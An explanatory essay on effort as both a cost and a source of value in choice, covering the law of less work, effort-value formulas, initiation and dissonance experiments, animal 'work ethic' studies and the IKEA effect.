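# Effort as both a cost and a source of value in human choice

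## Why effort is read as a sign of preference, and how it can also create value

Effort is the physical or mental work a person puts into reaching a goal. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists mostly treat it as a cost, which people bear for the sake of what it brings them. People often reason the same way in everyday life when they assume that someone who works hard for a thing must want it. But the work itself may also make the person value the thing more. Suppose someone spends a weekend building a bookshelf, and on Monday refuses a neighbour's offer of 150 dollars for it, well above the shop price of a similar shelf. There are two possible explanations for the refusal. The builder may have wanted exactly this shelf all along, and would have paid 200 dollars for it on Friday. Or the shelf may have been worth 80 dollars to the builder on Friday, and building it raised that value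 above 150.

The two explanations differ in where the value comes from. Prior value is what a goal or object was worth to the person before any effort went into it. Added value is any value that exists only because the person has worked, is working or will work for it. An observer, meaning any person or program that infers what someone wants from what they do, sees a single refusal on Monday and has to guess how much each kind of value contributed to it.

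### Effort and difficulty

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018), a review of the evidence that effort is both costly and valued, defines effort as the intensification of mental or physical activity toward a goal. People exert effort on purpose, and it accounts for part of the gap between what they can do and what they actually do. For example, someone who knows algebra can still get easy problems wrong by not trying.

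A task's difficulty is how much work it demands and how easy it is to fail. Holding seven items in memory is more difficult than holding three. People usually put more effort into harder tasks, but they try less when the reward is too small or the task is too demanding. An observer therefore can't tell how hard someone tried from the task's difficulty alone. For example, a student who gives up on a hopeless exam question after a minute has put in very little effort.

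These definitions are not settled. In *Towards a Definition of Efforts*, Massin (2017) complains that researchers in a dozen fields use the word "effort" but hardly any define it. He finds four implicit conceptions: effort as a feeling, as the output of an internal comparison, as the spending of a resource, and as the exertion of force. He thinks the feeling and comparison accounts are not strictly about effort, while the resource and force accounts pick out the same cases. He also notes that the philosopher Gwen Bradford takes effort as basic and explains difficulty in terms of it. Starting with the difficulty of the task instead is handier for experiments, because the experimenter can set the difficulty and then see what people do.

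### The law of least work

Massin traces the idea that people economise on work, or the "principle of least effort", to Ferrero in 1894. Psychologists most often cite Clark Hull's 1943 version, which he called the law of less work (many now say "least work"). Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) quote it in full in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. Hull wrote that if two courses of action have brought equal reward equally often and one takes more work, "the organism will gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence". The condition that rewards are equal is important for what follows.

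Hull had physical work in mind. Later writers assumed that the law also covered thinking, but Kool and colleagues found that nobody seemed to have tested this directly. In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a blue or purple number. If it was blue, they judged whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched that of the previous trial 90 per cent of the time in one deck but only 10 per cent in the other, so the second deck made people switch tasks more often, which is tiring. Nobody told them about the difference. On average they chose the easier deck on 68 per cent of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

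The experimenters had prepared for several less interesting explanations of such a result. A wish to finish early is unlikely to explain it, because participants believed the session would last a fixed hour whatever they chose. Avoiding mistakes doesn't seem to explain it either, since the 14 participants who made proportionally more errors on the easy deck still chose it 80 per cent of the time. Guessing what the experimenters hoped to see can hardly be the whole explanation, because 12 people who denied noticing any difference between the decks, even after hearing about it, picked the easy one on 71 per cent of trials.

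A much larger study, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, used the same kind of task with about 800 people and found a similar average, 65 per cent, with a wide standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The law holds well across a group but predicts any one person's choices less reliably, and some people in both studies showed no preference for the easy option.

### What an observer can conclude if effort only costs

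Suppose for the moment that effort is purely a cost. Write V for what the goal is worth to a person, C for the cost of the effort, and p for the chance that the effort succeeds. Someone who could have stayed at home, and who sets to work anyway, must expect to come out no worse off:

p × V ≥ C, and therefore V ≥ C / p

If the effort of building the shelf is equivalent to losing 60 dollars, and success is certain, the shelf must be worth at least 60 dollars to the builder. If there is an even chance that it will collapse, it must be worth at least 120. These are only minimums, since a person who values the shelf at 1,000 dollars would also build it. But the minimum rises with the effort, so an observer has a reason to read more work as a sign of stronger desire.

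People also accept smaller rewards to avoid work, which psychologists call effort discounting, and an observer can use these trades to estimate C. Someone who is indifferent between 8 dollars for an easy task and 10 dollars for a hard one is treating the extra work as a cost of 2 dollars. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that others can often see effort and that it is hard to fake, so it signals dedication in a way that declaring an interest does not.

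Inferring preference from effort requires more than the law of least work, though. The person must have had a real choice and a fair idea of the work involved, and the effort must not also bring some other benefit, such as colleagues' approval. This last condition is easily violated. In an abstract that Lewis (2026) reprints in *Inside the Mind*, Emily Zohar and Michael Inzlicht note that research on the law has often studied people in isolation from social influence. Their paper covers 12 studies with 1,957 participants, and the result, given in its title, is that effort norms encourage more exertion but not less. An observer who overlooks the norm will mistake effort prompted by other people for a sign that the person values the goal.

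All of these are problems with measuring V. A deeper one arises if working changes V.

### How effort can create value

On the standard economic account, a buyer should pay less for a product that takes effort to fetch or assemble than for the same product delivered ready to use, because the effort is an added cost. Inzlicht and colleagues collect evidence that the opposite sometimes happens. People save more and share less of the money they have earned than of money they received without effort. Mountaineers report valuing a climb because it is arduous, though Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal. They argue that effort can be a cost and add value at the same time, and they use two distinctions to classify the ways it adds value.

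Effort may add value to its product, meaning whatever it obtains or makes, such as a wage, a membership or a shelf. Or the activity itself may be valuable, whatever comes of it. Someone who builds a shelf over the weekend only because they love carpentry has gained something, but they have no reason to turn down a good price for the shelf on Monday, since they could sell it and build another.

The other distinction is when the value arises. It can arise after the work, as when earned money seems more one's own; during the work, as pleasure in the activity; or before the work, when the prospect of effort makes an option more attractive. Timing matters to an observer because value that arises only afterwards, and that the person did not foresee, cannot have influenced the decision to start, but anticipated value can. When it does, even the choice to begin is not a reliable measure of how much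 the person valued the option apart from the effort.

### The formulas

Inzlicht and colleagues begin from a general account of how people decide how hard to work. Each level of effort has an expected value:

Expected value of the effort = (sum, over all outcomes, of the probability of that outcome given the effort × its value) + value of the effort itself

The person picks the level that maximizes this total. Older models treat effort only as a cost, so the final term is always negative. The review changes the equation in two places, one for each thing that can gain value.

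If effort raises the value of the product, each outcome's value V becomes

V + w × effort × V, or V(1 + w × effort)

where w stands for how strongly effort counts for this particular person. With w at zero the old model returns. Take the builder's shelf, with a prior value of 80 dollars, ten hours of work and, to invent a figure, a w of 0.1 per hour. The finished shelf is worth 80 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 160 dollars. Half of that is prior value and half is added value, and the builder turns down 150.

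If effort is rewarding in itself, the change goes into the last term:

Value of the effort = reward of the effort − cost of the effort

If an hour of carpentry gives the builder 7 dollars' worth of satisfaction but involves toil the builder would pay 5 dollars to avoid, then ten hours of the work itself leave the builder 20 dollars better off. The shelf is still worth 80 dollars.

If the shelf collapses on Sunday night, the two formulas give different results. Under the product formula, a ruined shelf worth nothing earns no bonus, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. If the collapse counts as a loss, say −20 dollars for spoilt timber and some embarrassment, the ten hours double it to −40, since effort magnifies losses as well as gains. Under the formula for the effort itself, the builder keeps the 70 dollars' worth of satisfaction, because it came during the work and did not depend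 on the result. The 50-dollar cost of the toil also remains, so the work itself is still worth 20 dollars on balance. The formulas also differ before the outcome is known. Raising the prize, or the chance of getting it, gives the product bonus more weight in the decision but does not change the reward of the activity.

In the product formula, effort multiplies an outcome's value by a positive number, so it can make a good outcome better but can never make a bad one good. This is hard to reconcile with some of the research the formula is meant to cover. If people raise their opinion of an outcome to justify the work behind it, they should raise it most when the outcome is disappointing. Inzlicht and colleagues also allow that people may instead play down unrewarded effort to spare themselves the disappointment. They present the equations as one of many possible models. A constant w also implies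 that every extra hour adds the same amount of value, which they doubt is always true. Some effects may be a single jump from no effort to some effort, and past a certain point more work puts people off.

A more flexible formula comes from Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*. Their participants chose between money and an item that came with varying amounts of stair climbing. Among those who had experience of the real climb and had the real item in front of them, more effort lowered the item's value when the climb lay ahead and raised it when the climb was over. That is very nearly the bookshelf on Friday and the bookshelf on Monday. In simplified notation their model is

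V × [1 + k × gain(effort) − (1 − k) × loss(effort)]

where gain and loss each grow as a power of effort, and k, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the gain gets. It can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, and individual participants showed all of these patterns even in the same situation. The authors report that it fitted people's choices better than earlier models. It also has five adjustable numbers, and they did not preregister the study, so the split between past and future effort deserves more confidence for now than the exact equation. Since everything in the model multiplies V, it has no place for someone who enjoys climbing stairs with nothing at the top.

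None of this refutes Hull's law of least work, which compares options with equal rewards. If effort changes how rewarding an option is, the rewards are no longer equal. In *Effort paradox redux*, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) include this among three possible ways to resolve the paradox: people who seek out effort are maximising reward, as the law allows. The second is that the value of effort is an illusion, because people credit the effort with a good feeling that came from the outcome. The third is that being both drawn to effort and averse to it is useful, since it keeps people from doing too little or too much. The illusion account would matter more to a theorist of motivation than to an observer, because a person who mistakenly believes the work was worthwhile may make the same choices as someone for whom it was.

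### Four ways effort adds value

The 2018 review lists twelve theories and phenomena. Most of the evidence on people falls under four headings, sorted below by the two distinctions.

| Phenomenon | What gains worth | When the value arises |
|---|---|---|
| Effort justification: liking an outcome more because one worked or suffered to get it | The product | After the work |
| IKEA effect: valuing an object more because one made or assembled it oneself | The product | After the work |
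| Sunk-cost effect: carrying on because of money, time or effort that one cannot recover | The product | After the part of the work already done |
| Enjoyment of challenge: liking a task because it is hard | Mainly the effort itself | During the work, and before it when people look forward to it |

The sunk-cost row fits least well. Inzlicht and colleagues classify it with the product, but researchers observe persistence, often with no finished product to value, and a person can persist with a project without liking it any better. The evidence is also lopsided. Seven of the review's twelve entries concern only the product and only value that arises after the work, and Inzlicht and colleagues say that much less research has looked at value that arises during or before it.

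## Liking a reward more after working for it

Members of a club with a hard selection process tend to think highly of it. One possible reason is effort justification, meaning that the struggle to get in raised their opinion of the club. Another is that only people who were already keen put up with the selection, while an easy club also admits less keen people. In that case, the members' high opinion reflects only how much they valued the club beforehand. Aronson and Mills described this problem in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959) and avoided it by randomly assigning people to a harsh initiation, a gentle one or none.

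### The initiation experiments

Their participants were 63 college women who had signed up for group discussions on the psychology of sex. Each believed she was replacing someone who had left a group that had been meeting for several weeks. A third of the women joined straight away. The rest first had to take an "embarrassment test", supposedly to check that they could talk freely. In the severe version, they read aloud 12 obscene words and two vivid sexual passages from novels while the experimenter watched for blushing. In the mild version, they read five sex-related words that were not obscene, such as "virgin". The experimenter stressed that the test was voluntary but that they could not join without taking it. One woman declined, and everyone who took the test passed.

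Each woman then put on headphones and heard what she thought was her new group talking in other rooms. It was a recording of three students discussing the sexual behaviour of animals, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The experimenter had asked her only to listen this time, since she hadn't done the reading, so she didn't discover that the discussion was recorded. Afterwards she rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

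| Initiation | Discussion (out of 135) | Members (out of 120) | Total (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 89.9 | 166.7 |
| Mild | 81.8 | 89.3 | 171.1 |
| Severe | 97.6 | 97.7 | 195.3 |

The women who had the severe test gave the highest ratings, and the mild test made almost no difference. The published total for the group without a test is 3.4 points lower than the sum of its parts, so at least one figure in that row is wrong, but the error is too small to affect this pattern. The gap between the severe and mild groups was about 1.4 points per scale, or roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation. With 21 women in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The women who had no test gave the discussion about 9 out of 15 on average, so they don't seem to have found it as worthless as Aronson and Mills intended.

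The tests were assigned at random, so only luck could have made the severe group much keener to join beforehand. Something about the test raised the ratings, but it is less clear what. Natalia and Alphonse Chapanis, who reviewed the first years of this research in 1964, objected that a person in such an experiment has many thoughts, some of which fit together while others clash. An experimenter who attributes the result to one clash has to show that the others didn't matter.

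The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) lists several other possible causes for the result of the embarrassment test. The passages may have aroused the women or made them more curious about the group. Women who were nervous after the test may have been relieved that the discussion was so tame. The discussion might also have seemed pleasant compared with reading obscenities to a stranger. And since everyone passed, passing the harder test may have put those women in a better mood.

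Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out these explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) by using electric shocks instead of sexual material. Half of the participants thought the shocks were part of a screening test of their objectivity for joining a discussion club. The other half thought they were just taking part in a psychology experiment. Within each half, some people received strong shocks, which most of them rated "extremely unpleasant", and others received weak ones. Everyone then heard a recorded discussion about cheating in college, which the experimenters had again made as dull as they could.

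Among people trying to join the club, those who had stronger shocks rated both the discussion and the members more highly. The British Psychological Society reports that stronger shocks had no such effect among the others. This comparison is the most informative part of the study because both sets of people felt the same pain and then heard the same recording, so relief and contrast should have affected them equally. Pain raised people's opinion of the group only when they had to endure it to get in. The experimenters also varied what they told people about having passed. Would-be members who heard that they had passed liked the group less, so a good mood after success can't be the explanation either.

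Later attempts have given the effect less support. *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (Kamau, 2013) put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half of them a reward just for completing it. The effect of severity depended on the reward. The British Psychological Society's article counts the study as a failed replication but dismisses it because the initiation consisted of subtraction problems, which are nothing like a real initiation ceremony. That is a reasonable objection for someone interested in ceremonies, but the use of subtraction makes the study more relevant to effort, because subtraction is work. The two classic experiments used embarrassment and electric shocks, which are forms of suffering, so they provide little evidence about whether hard work alone has the same effect.

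Studies of real initiations don't offer much support either. Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?*, followed six sets of recruits through the months-long induction of an American fraternity and found little evidence that harsher treatment brought them closer to the group. Cimino says in The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022) that hazing and solidarity had some slight positive relationships, but that how much fun the recruits had mattered far more. The study covered only one fraternity and didn't assign recruits at random, and solidarity isn't quite the same as liking. Still, it suggests that other factors can easily outweigh any effect of suffering.

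### Removing a conflict

Aronson and Mills based their prediction on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. The theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts are relevant to each other but inconsistent, and that they try to get rid of the discomfort. In the initiation experiment it works roughly like this:

1. A woman knows that she read obscene words to a stranger in order to join a group.
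2. She hears the group, and notices that it is boring.
3. The second thought implies that she shouldn't have bothered with the test, so it conflicts with the first, and the conflict is unpleasant.
4. She can't undo the test. She could tell herself that it wasn't so bad, but this gets harder to believe the worse the test was.
5. So she finds merits in the discussion instead, and the conflict shrinks.

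Step 4 explains why the mild test had no effect. A woman who had read out the word "virgin" had little to justify and could easily dismiss it. The theory may also explain why ratings of the discussion rose more than ratings of the participants, since the discussion, rather than the participants, made the test look pointless. Aronson and Mills acknowledge that women in the other two groups may instead have been too polite to criticise fellow students.

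In theory, people change their opinion to relieve the discomfort of the inconsistency. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* (2020), a study of brain responses to reward, describes the change as a process that reduces the inconsistency. Aronson and Mills made the discussion so dull because an excellent one would have justified the test, leaving people with no discomfort and so no reason to change their minds.

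### Inferring one's own liking

Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people could arrive at the same opinions without conflict. In his self-perception theory, people often have no clear inner sense of their own attitudes, so they infer them from what they do, much as they would infer someone else's. The BCcampus textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* describes this as using our own behaviour as a guide to our thoughts and feelings.

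On this view, a woman asked to rate the group isn't quite sure what she thinks of it. She remembers taking an embarrassing test to get in, and people don't usually do that for something they don't care about, so she concludes that she must like the group. The harsher the test, the more liking she infers. She infers her preference from her effort, just as an outside observer would. To support his theory, Bem described a dissonance experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the participants' attitudes. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the participants' own answers, although the outsiders had no conflict to resolve.

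If Bem is right, some of the apparent added value may have existed before the effort. Women who took the mild test may have wanted to join just as much as the others, but only the severe test let women find out how much they wanted to. They could have learned something true from it about their prior wish to join, but nothing about the discussion, because they agreed to the test before hearing any of the discussion. To the extent that they used their effort as evidence about the discussion, they were making a mistake.

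*Counterfinality*, a paper on how people judge the means to a goal, offers a related explanation. People tend to assume that a method that harms one of their goals must be especially good for another, as with foul-tasting medicine. An initiation harms the goal of avoiding humiliation, so people may see it as an especially effective way to get what they wanted from the group. This explanation again requires an inference but no discomfort.

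Gerard and Mathewson's experiment doesn't distinguish between Festinger's theory and Bem's. Both predict the result, because a person who took the shocks for the sake of science has nothing to justify about the discussion group and no grounds to infer that they like it. The theories differ on whether discomfort contributes to the change in attitude. *Motivated explanation*, a review of how motives shape reasoning, reports that physical arousal seems crucial to reducing dissonance, and that people must attribute the arousal to their own freely chosen behaviour. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this with a dummy pill. People who had written an essay against their own opinion changed their minds less if they believed that the pill was making them tense. Bem's theory doesn't involve tension, so it doesn't explain why the pill should matter. But applying this result from essay writing to effort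 assumes that the same process is at work in both.

### Whether rationalizing is a mistake

Both theories make effort justification look like a kind of error, but in *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that the rationalization behind it is often useful. He points out that people act not only on reasoning but also on instinct, habit and social norms, which often contain good information that the person has never put into words. After acting, people make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. The person didn't act for those reasons, but adopting them turns the information in a habit or norm into beliefs and desires that the person can reason with next time.

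People may infer that a reward is good from how hard they worked for it. This inference is sensible if people mostly work hard for things that are worth having. Similarly, someone who always avoids a certain path at night because everyone in the village does might conclude that the path is dangerous. They may well be right, and they can then warn a visitor or decide to carry a lamp.

The main difficulty is that the invented reason can only be as good as whatever produced the behaviour. In the initiation experiments, chance determined how much each woman suffered, so her suffering contained no information about the quality of the discussion. The same is true of effort prompted by a salesman's trick or a bad habit. People will still talk themselves into valuing the result, and may then choose it again for what now seems a good reason. Cushman's argument is about why the mind might have this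 tendency in general. It can be correct even if the tendency produces mistakes in the laboratory, but it doesn't make the higher ratings accurate.

### A large test of dissonance that did not involve effort

David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a replication of a cognitive dissonance experiment in 2024. The replication involved nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. They used induced compliance, a procedure in which people do something that contradicts their opinions and the experimenter then checks whether those opinions have changed.

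*Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues that Vaidis helped to revise, describes an experiment in which two groups of students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse, and simply told the other to write. A third group wrote about a neutral topic. Both groups who wrote about fees moved about one point on a nine-point scale towards what they had written, more than the neutral group moved. The two fees groups differed by less than 0.05 of a standard deviation, although dissonance researchers had held for decades that people change their minds only if they feel they chose to act.

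These results don't test effort justification directly, because the students didn't work to obtain anything or rate a reward. Although writing the essay did shift their opinions, the study weakens the support that effort justification gets from the wider theory of dissonance. Dissonance researchers treated choice as the sign that they were dealing with dissonance and not something else, and that sign has turned out to be unreliable, at least in this procedure. Aronson and Mills's experiment can't show whether choice matters, because they told everyone who faced a test that it was voluntary.

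The result is also hard to explain with Bem's self-perception theory. If I write an essay because someone told me to, I have no reason to infer that I agree with it. Buttlar and colleagues mention self-perception as a possible alternative, along with self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by arguments they have just come up with. Self-persuasion seems to fit better because it doesn't depend on choice. But it explains little about initiations, since people who read obscenities aloud to join a discussion group aren't coming up with arguments for the group as they read.

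The argument over the replication continues. People who wrote against their views reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group, as dissonance theory predicts, though this finding was exploratory. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who felt freer to choose, whatever the experimenter had told them, changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues replied that critics had come up with this explanation only after seeing the results.

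### Animals that prefer what they worked for

Animals such as pigeons probably don't reason that a reward must be good because they worked hard for it. If they still value a reward more after working for it, a simpler process than justification can produce the effect, and might produce it in people too.

Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, trained eight pigeons to peck a white circle. Half of the trials required one peck and the other half required 20. Two coloured keys then lit up, only one of which brought food when pecked. The colours that followed one peck were different from those that followed 20, but the food was identical. After the birds had learned which colours brought food, they practised for another 20 sessions. Then the experimenters offered them a choice between the two food colours, which they had never seen together. The birds chose the colour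 from the 20-peck trials 69 per cent of the time.

This is consistent with the law of least work. A bird choosing between one peck and 20 still to come will normally choose one. Here the work was over before the colour appeared, and each colour had needed a single peck to bring the same food. The birds showed the preference whether the test began with 20 pecks, one peck or none, so they hadn't just learned a rule such as "after 20 pecks, go for green". In training they pecked slightly less at the colour that followed 20 pecks, which suggests the extra work hadn't left them more excited.

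The birds also had to choose between the two colours that never led to food, and they picked the one from the 20-peck trials 84 per cent of the time. Clement and colleagues suggest that a food colour passes some of its value to the colour beside it. If so, the preference was oddly larger for the colour beside the food colour than for the food colour itself, although with eight birds the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also report finding no preference in a preliminary experiment in which they trained the birds on one colour at a time.

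Other laboratories have struggled to repeat the finding. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007) report six unsuccessful attempts, in an abstract that the Behaviorist Book Club reprints. In the sixth, the pigeons took much longer to start pecking when more pecks were required, so they evidently disliked the work, but they still showed no preference between the colours that followed. Arantes and Grace (2008), in *Failure to obtain value enhancement by within-trial contrast*, also failed to find the effect. The extra 20 sessions of practice and the birds' earlier history may have mattered, but an effect that depends on such details is a weak basis for claims about human psychology.

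*Pigeons shift their preference toward locations of food that take more effort* provides some support from a different procedure. The birds began with a favourite feeder. The experimenters then required one peck for food from the favourite and 30 for food from the other. The birds' preference for the favourite fell, but there wasn't a similar drop when the amount of work was unrelated to which feeder delivered the food.

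In *Cost can increase preference in starlings*, Kacelnik and Marsh (2002) made starlings fly one metre either four or 16 times to reach a coloured key, which gave the same food in both cases. When the birds later chose between the colours without having to fly first, most preferred the colour that had followed 16 flights. Inzlicht and colleagues cite studies from several laboratories in which rats appeared to value food more after harder work. Some of these studies measured how often the rats licked, which is evidence of value that doesn't depend on a choice between options.

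Inzlicht and colleagues include locusts in the same list, but the locust study didn't involve effort. Pompilio and colleagues (2006) let locusts feed from one source when they were hungry and from another when they were well fed. The locusts later preferred the source from when they were hungry, although both had given the same food. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik had already found the same preference in 12 starlings (*Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*). These results suggest that work may add value partly by leaving the animal in a worse state, as hunger can.

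### Contrast and need

Animal researchers have two main explanations for how a bad state could make a reward seem better. Clement and colleagues favour contrast, the idea that a reward seems better after an unpleasant state because the improvement is larger. Suppose, in made-up units, that seeing either of two colours that signal food puts a pigeon at +10. If the first colour appears after one peck has left the pigeon at −1, the improvement is 11, and if the second appears after 20 pecks have left it at −5, the improvement is 15. A bird that remembers each colour by the size of the improvement will prefer the one that followed 20 pecks, even though it ended up at +10 both times.

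In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Zentall (2021), one of the original experimenters, describes the change as relief from frustration. He reports that other unpleasant events have the same effect as pecking. Pigeons preferred a signal that followed a delay to one that didn't, and a signal that followed the absence of food to one that followed food. A short wait hardly makes a pigeon hungrier, so these results suggest that the unpleasantness itself is enough to produce the preference.

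The other explanation is state-dependent valuation. Here the reward does more good when the animal needs it more, and the animal remembers how much good it did. Suppose that the benefit of having energy reserves is the square root of their size, so that each extra unit helps less than the one before. Take a bird with reserves of 16 that finds nine units of food:

√25 − √16 = 5 − 4 = 1

The food adds 1 to its benefit. For a bird with no reserves, the same food adds three times as much:

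√9 − √0 = 3 − 0 = 3

A bird that has encountered a red key when full and a green key when starving will remember the green key as better. But when it later chooses between them, it is equally hungry whichever it picks, so nine units of food from either key will do it the same amount of good.

Effort matters here because it uses up energy. Suppose a bird with reserves of 16 burns nine units to reach the green key and practically nothing to reach the red one. It arrives at the green key with 7 left, and the food brings it back to 16. The gain from eating is √16 − √7, or about 1.35. At the red key the gain is 1, as before, so the bird remembers green as better and chooses it. Over the whole trip, though, the green key leaves the bird where it started, while the red key takes it from 16 to 25. The bird prefers the colour that leaves it with less energy because it remembers how much the food helped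 but doesn't count the energy it used to get there.

People may do something similar. A hiker who always drinks one brand of lemonade at the top of a mountain, and another brand at home after lunch, might start to prefer the first brand in the supermarket. An observer who saw only the purchase would probably conclude that the first brand tastes better to the hiker, though the two may taste exactly the same.

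The two explanations overlap, since losing energy makes an animal hungry or tired, which is unpleasant. They make different predictions when an animal has an unpleasant experience without losing energy. Zentall's results with delays support contrast. But in three later experiments, starlings overvalued rewards that followed more movement but not rewards that followed only a longer wait, which supports state-dependent valuation. Still, 20 pecks can't use much of a pigeon's energy, so if the original pigeon result is real, contrast explains it more easily. Both processes may exist, and their strength may vary between species and tasks.

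### Tests that separate the accounts

The table shows what each of the four accounts predicts where they disagree. Some entries are debatable because none of the accounts is precise enough to make a clear prediction in every case.

| Situation | Dissonance | Self-perception | Contrast | State-dependent valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person suffers, but not for the sake of the reward | No extra liking | No extra liking | Extra liking | Extra liking if the reward meets a need that the suffering created |
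| The person blames the discomfort on something else, such as a pill | Little or no extra liking | Extra liking | Extra liking | Extra liking |
| An animal works that cannot give itself reasons | No extra liking | No extra liking | Extra liking | Extra liking |

Gerard and Mathewson's experiment tests the first situation. Strong shocks raised people's opinion of the group only if they had taken the shocks in order to join, which counts against contrast as an explanation of initiations. State-dependent valuation doesn't fit either, because a dull talk about cheating doesn't meet any need that an electric shock creates. The animal studies belong to the last row and support these simpler mechanisms. Both sets of results can be right if people have the simple mechanisms as well as more reflective ones, but then a pigeon's preference doesn't explain why people like groups that mistreated them.

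Alessandri, Darcheville and Zentall tried to bring the two kinds of research together in *Cognitive dissonance in children: Justification of effort or contrast?* (2008). They gave children a version of the pigeon task, with mouse clicks in place of pecks. Zentall reports that the children preferred the stimulus that had followed more clicks. In initiation studies, people may reasonably assume that a group with a tough entrance test is a good one, but these children had no group to join and no reputation to go by. So the effect doesn't seem to need a social setting, and Zentall thinks that contrast may be enough to explain it.

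This is weaker evidence for contrast than it looks, because the children clicked in order to get the reward and so could also have justified the clicks or inferred from them that they liked it. All four accounts are compatible with the result, though state-dependent valuation is the least likely because clicking takes so little energy. A better test would copy Gerard and Mathewson's design by having some children click to make a shape appear and others click just as often for an unrelated reason before the same shape appears. Both groups should come to prefer shapes that follow more clicking if contrast is at work, but only the first group should if the children are justifying their effort or inferring a liking from it.

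In another study, adults did a similar task and also preferred the stimulus they had worked harder for. When the experimenters asked why, most said they didn't know. Zentall takes this to mean that they learned the preference unconsciously, probably by a mechanism like the pigeons'. Their answers do make deliberate justification unlikely in this task, since people who had talked themselves into a preference should be able to give their reasons. But people often can't say where their attitudes come from, and the inferences Bem describes could be just as hard to report.

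## Valuing what one has made

The women in Aronson and Mills's experiment endured an initiation to join a group that somebody else had formed. Someone who builds a bookshelf has made the thing they are judging, which could add value in ways that an initiation can't. For example, the shelf is evidence of the builder's skill and may feel more like their own than one from a shop.

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) ran four experiments to test whether people value a thing more for having made it. They named the effect after the Swedish company whose furniture usually requires assembly. They mostly used standard products that left no room for personal taste, because people have an obvious reason to pay more for something they designed to suit themselves.

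### Boxes, cranes and Lego

Norton and colleagues first randomly assigned 52 students either to assemble a plain black IKEA storage box or to inspect a ready-made one. Each student then named the most they would pay for the box, knowing that the experimenters would draw a price at random. Those who had bid at least that price would buy the box at the price drawn, and the rest would not get it. This rule gives people a reason to bid what the box is worth to them, because someone who values it at 80 cents but bids 50 will miss a bargain if the price is 60, and if they bid a dollar they may have to pay 90 cents.

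Builders bid an average of 78 cents for the box, compared with 48 cents for non-builders. Builders also liked it more, rating it 3.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.5, though 3.8 is still just below the midpoint. Because builders were chosen at random, the extra 30 cents is probably value added by building the box.

The next experiment involved 106 people in a student centre. Some folded a paper crane or frog from instructions and bid 23 cents on average to keep it. Others, who hadn't folded anything, bid 5 cents for the same creations. Another group bid 27 cents for cranes and frogs made by two experienced folders, so the beginners valued their own work about as highly as outsiders valued an expert's. Folders don't seem to have realised that others would value their work less. When 14 more students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents and guessed that the average student would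 bid 21.

In the Lego experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each person bid on their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder for each set paid what they had bid. This rule gives people a reason to bid a little below what a set is worth to them, so the amounts aren't comparable with those for the boxes.

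| What people did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a finished model | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built a model | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built a model and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the people who had built a model and left it standing bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who had taken theirs apart bid about half as much, even though they could have rebuilt it in a few minutes if they had won it.

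The last experiment used the storage box again, with 39 participants. Those who finished the box bid $1.46 on average, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour adds value only when it succeeds. This experiment can't establish that on its own, because nobody in it bid on a box without having worked on one, so the work may have added some value to the unfinished boxes too. The unfinished boxes were also slightly worse, since the buyer would have to finish them.

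### How large the effect is

Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, her doctoral dissertation, combined 45 results on how making a product affects its value to the maker. To compare bids in cents with ratings on a scale, she expressed each result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. In the first storage-box experiment the averages were 30 cents apart and the standard deviation was about 53 cents:

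d = 30 / 53 ≈ 0.57

Pelled's average across the 45 results also happens to be 0.57. If bids followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would mean that a randomly chosen builder outbids a randomly chosen non-builder about 66 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Results varied widely across the studies behind this average, and Pelled estimates that about 79 per cent of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Besides Lego and boxes, the studies used T-shirts, skis, meal kits, software and investment portfolios, and in many studies people designed the product to their own taste. Surprisingly, the average effect was almost the same with customization (0.58) as without it (0.56).

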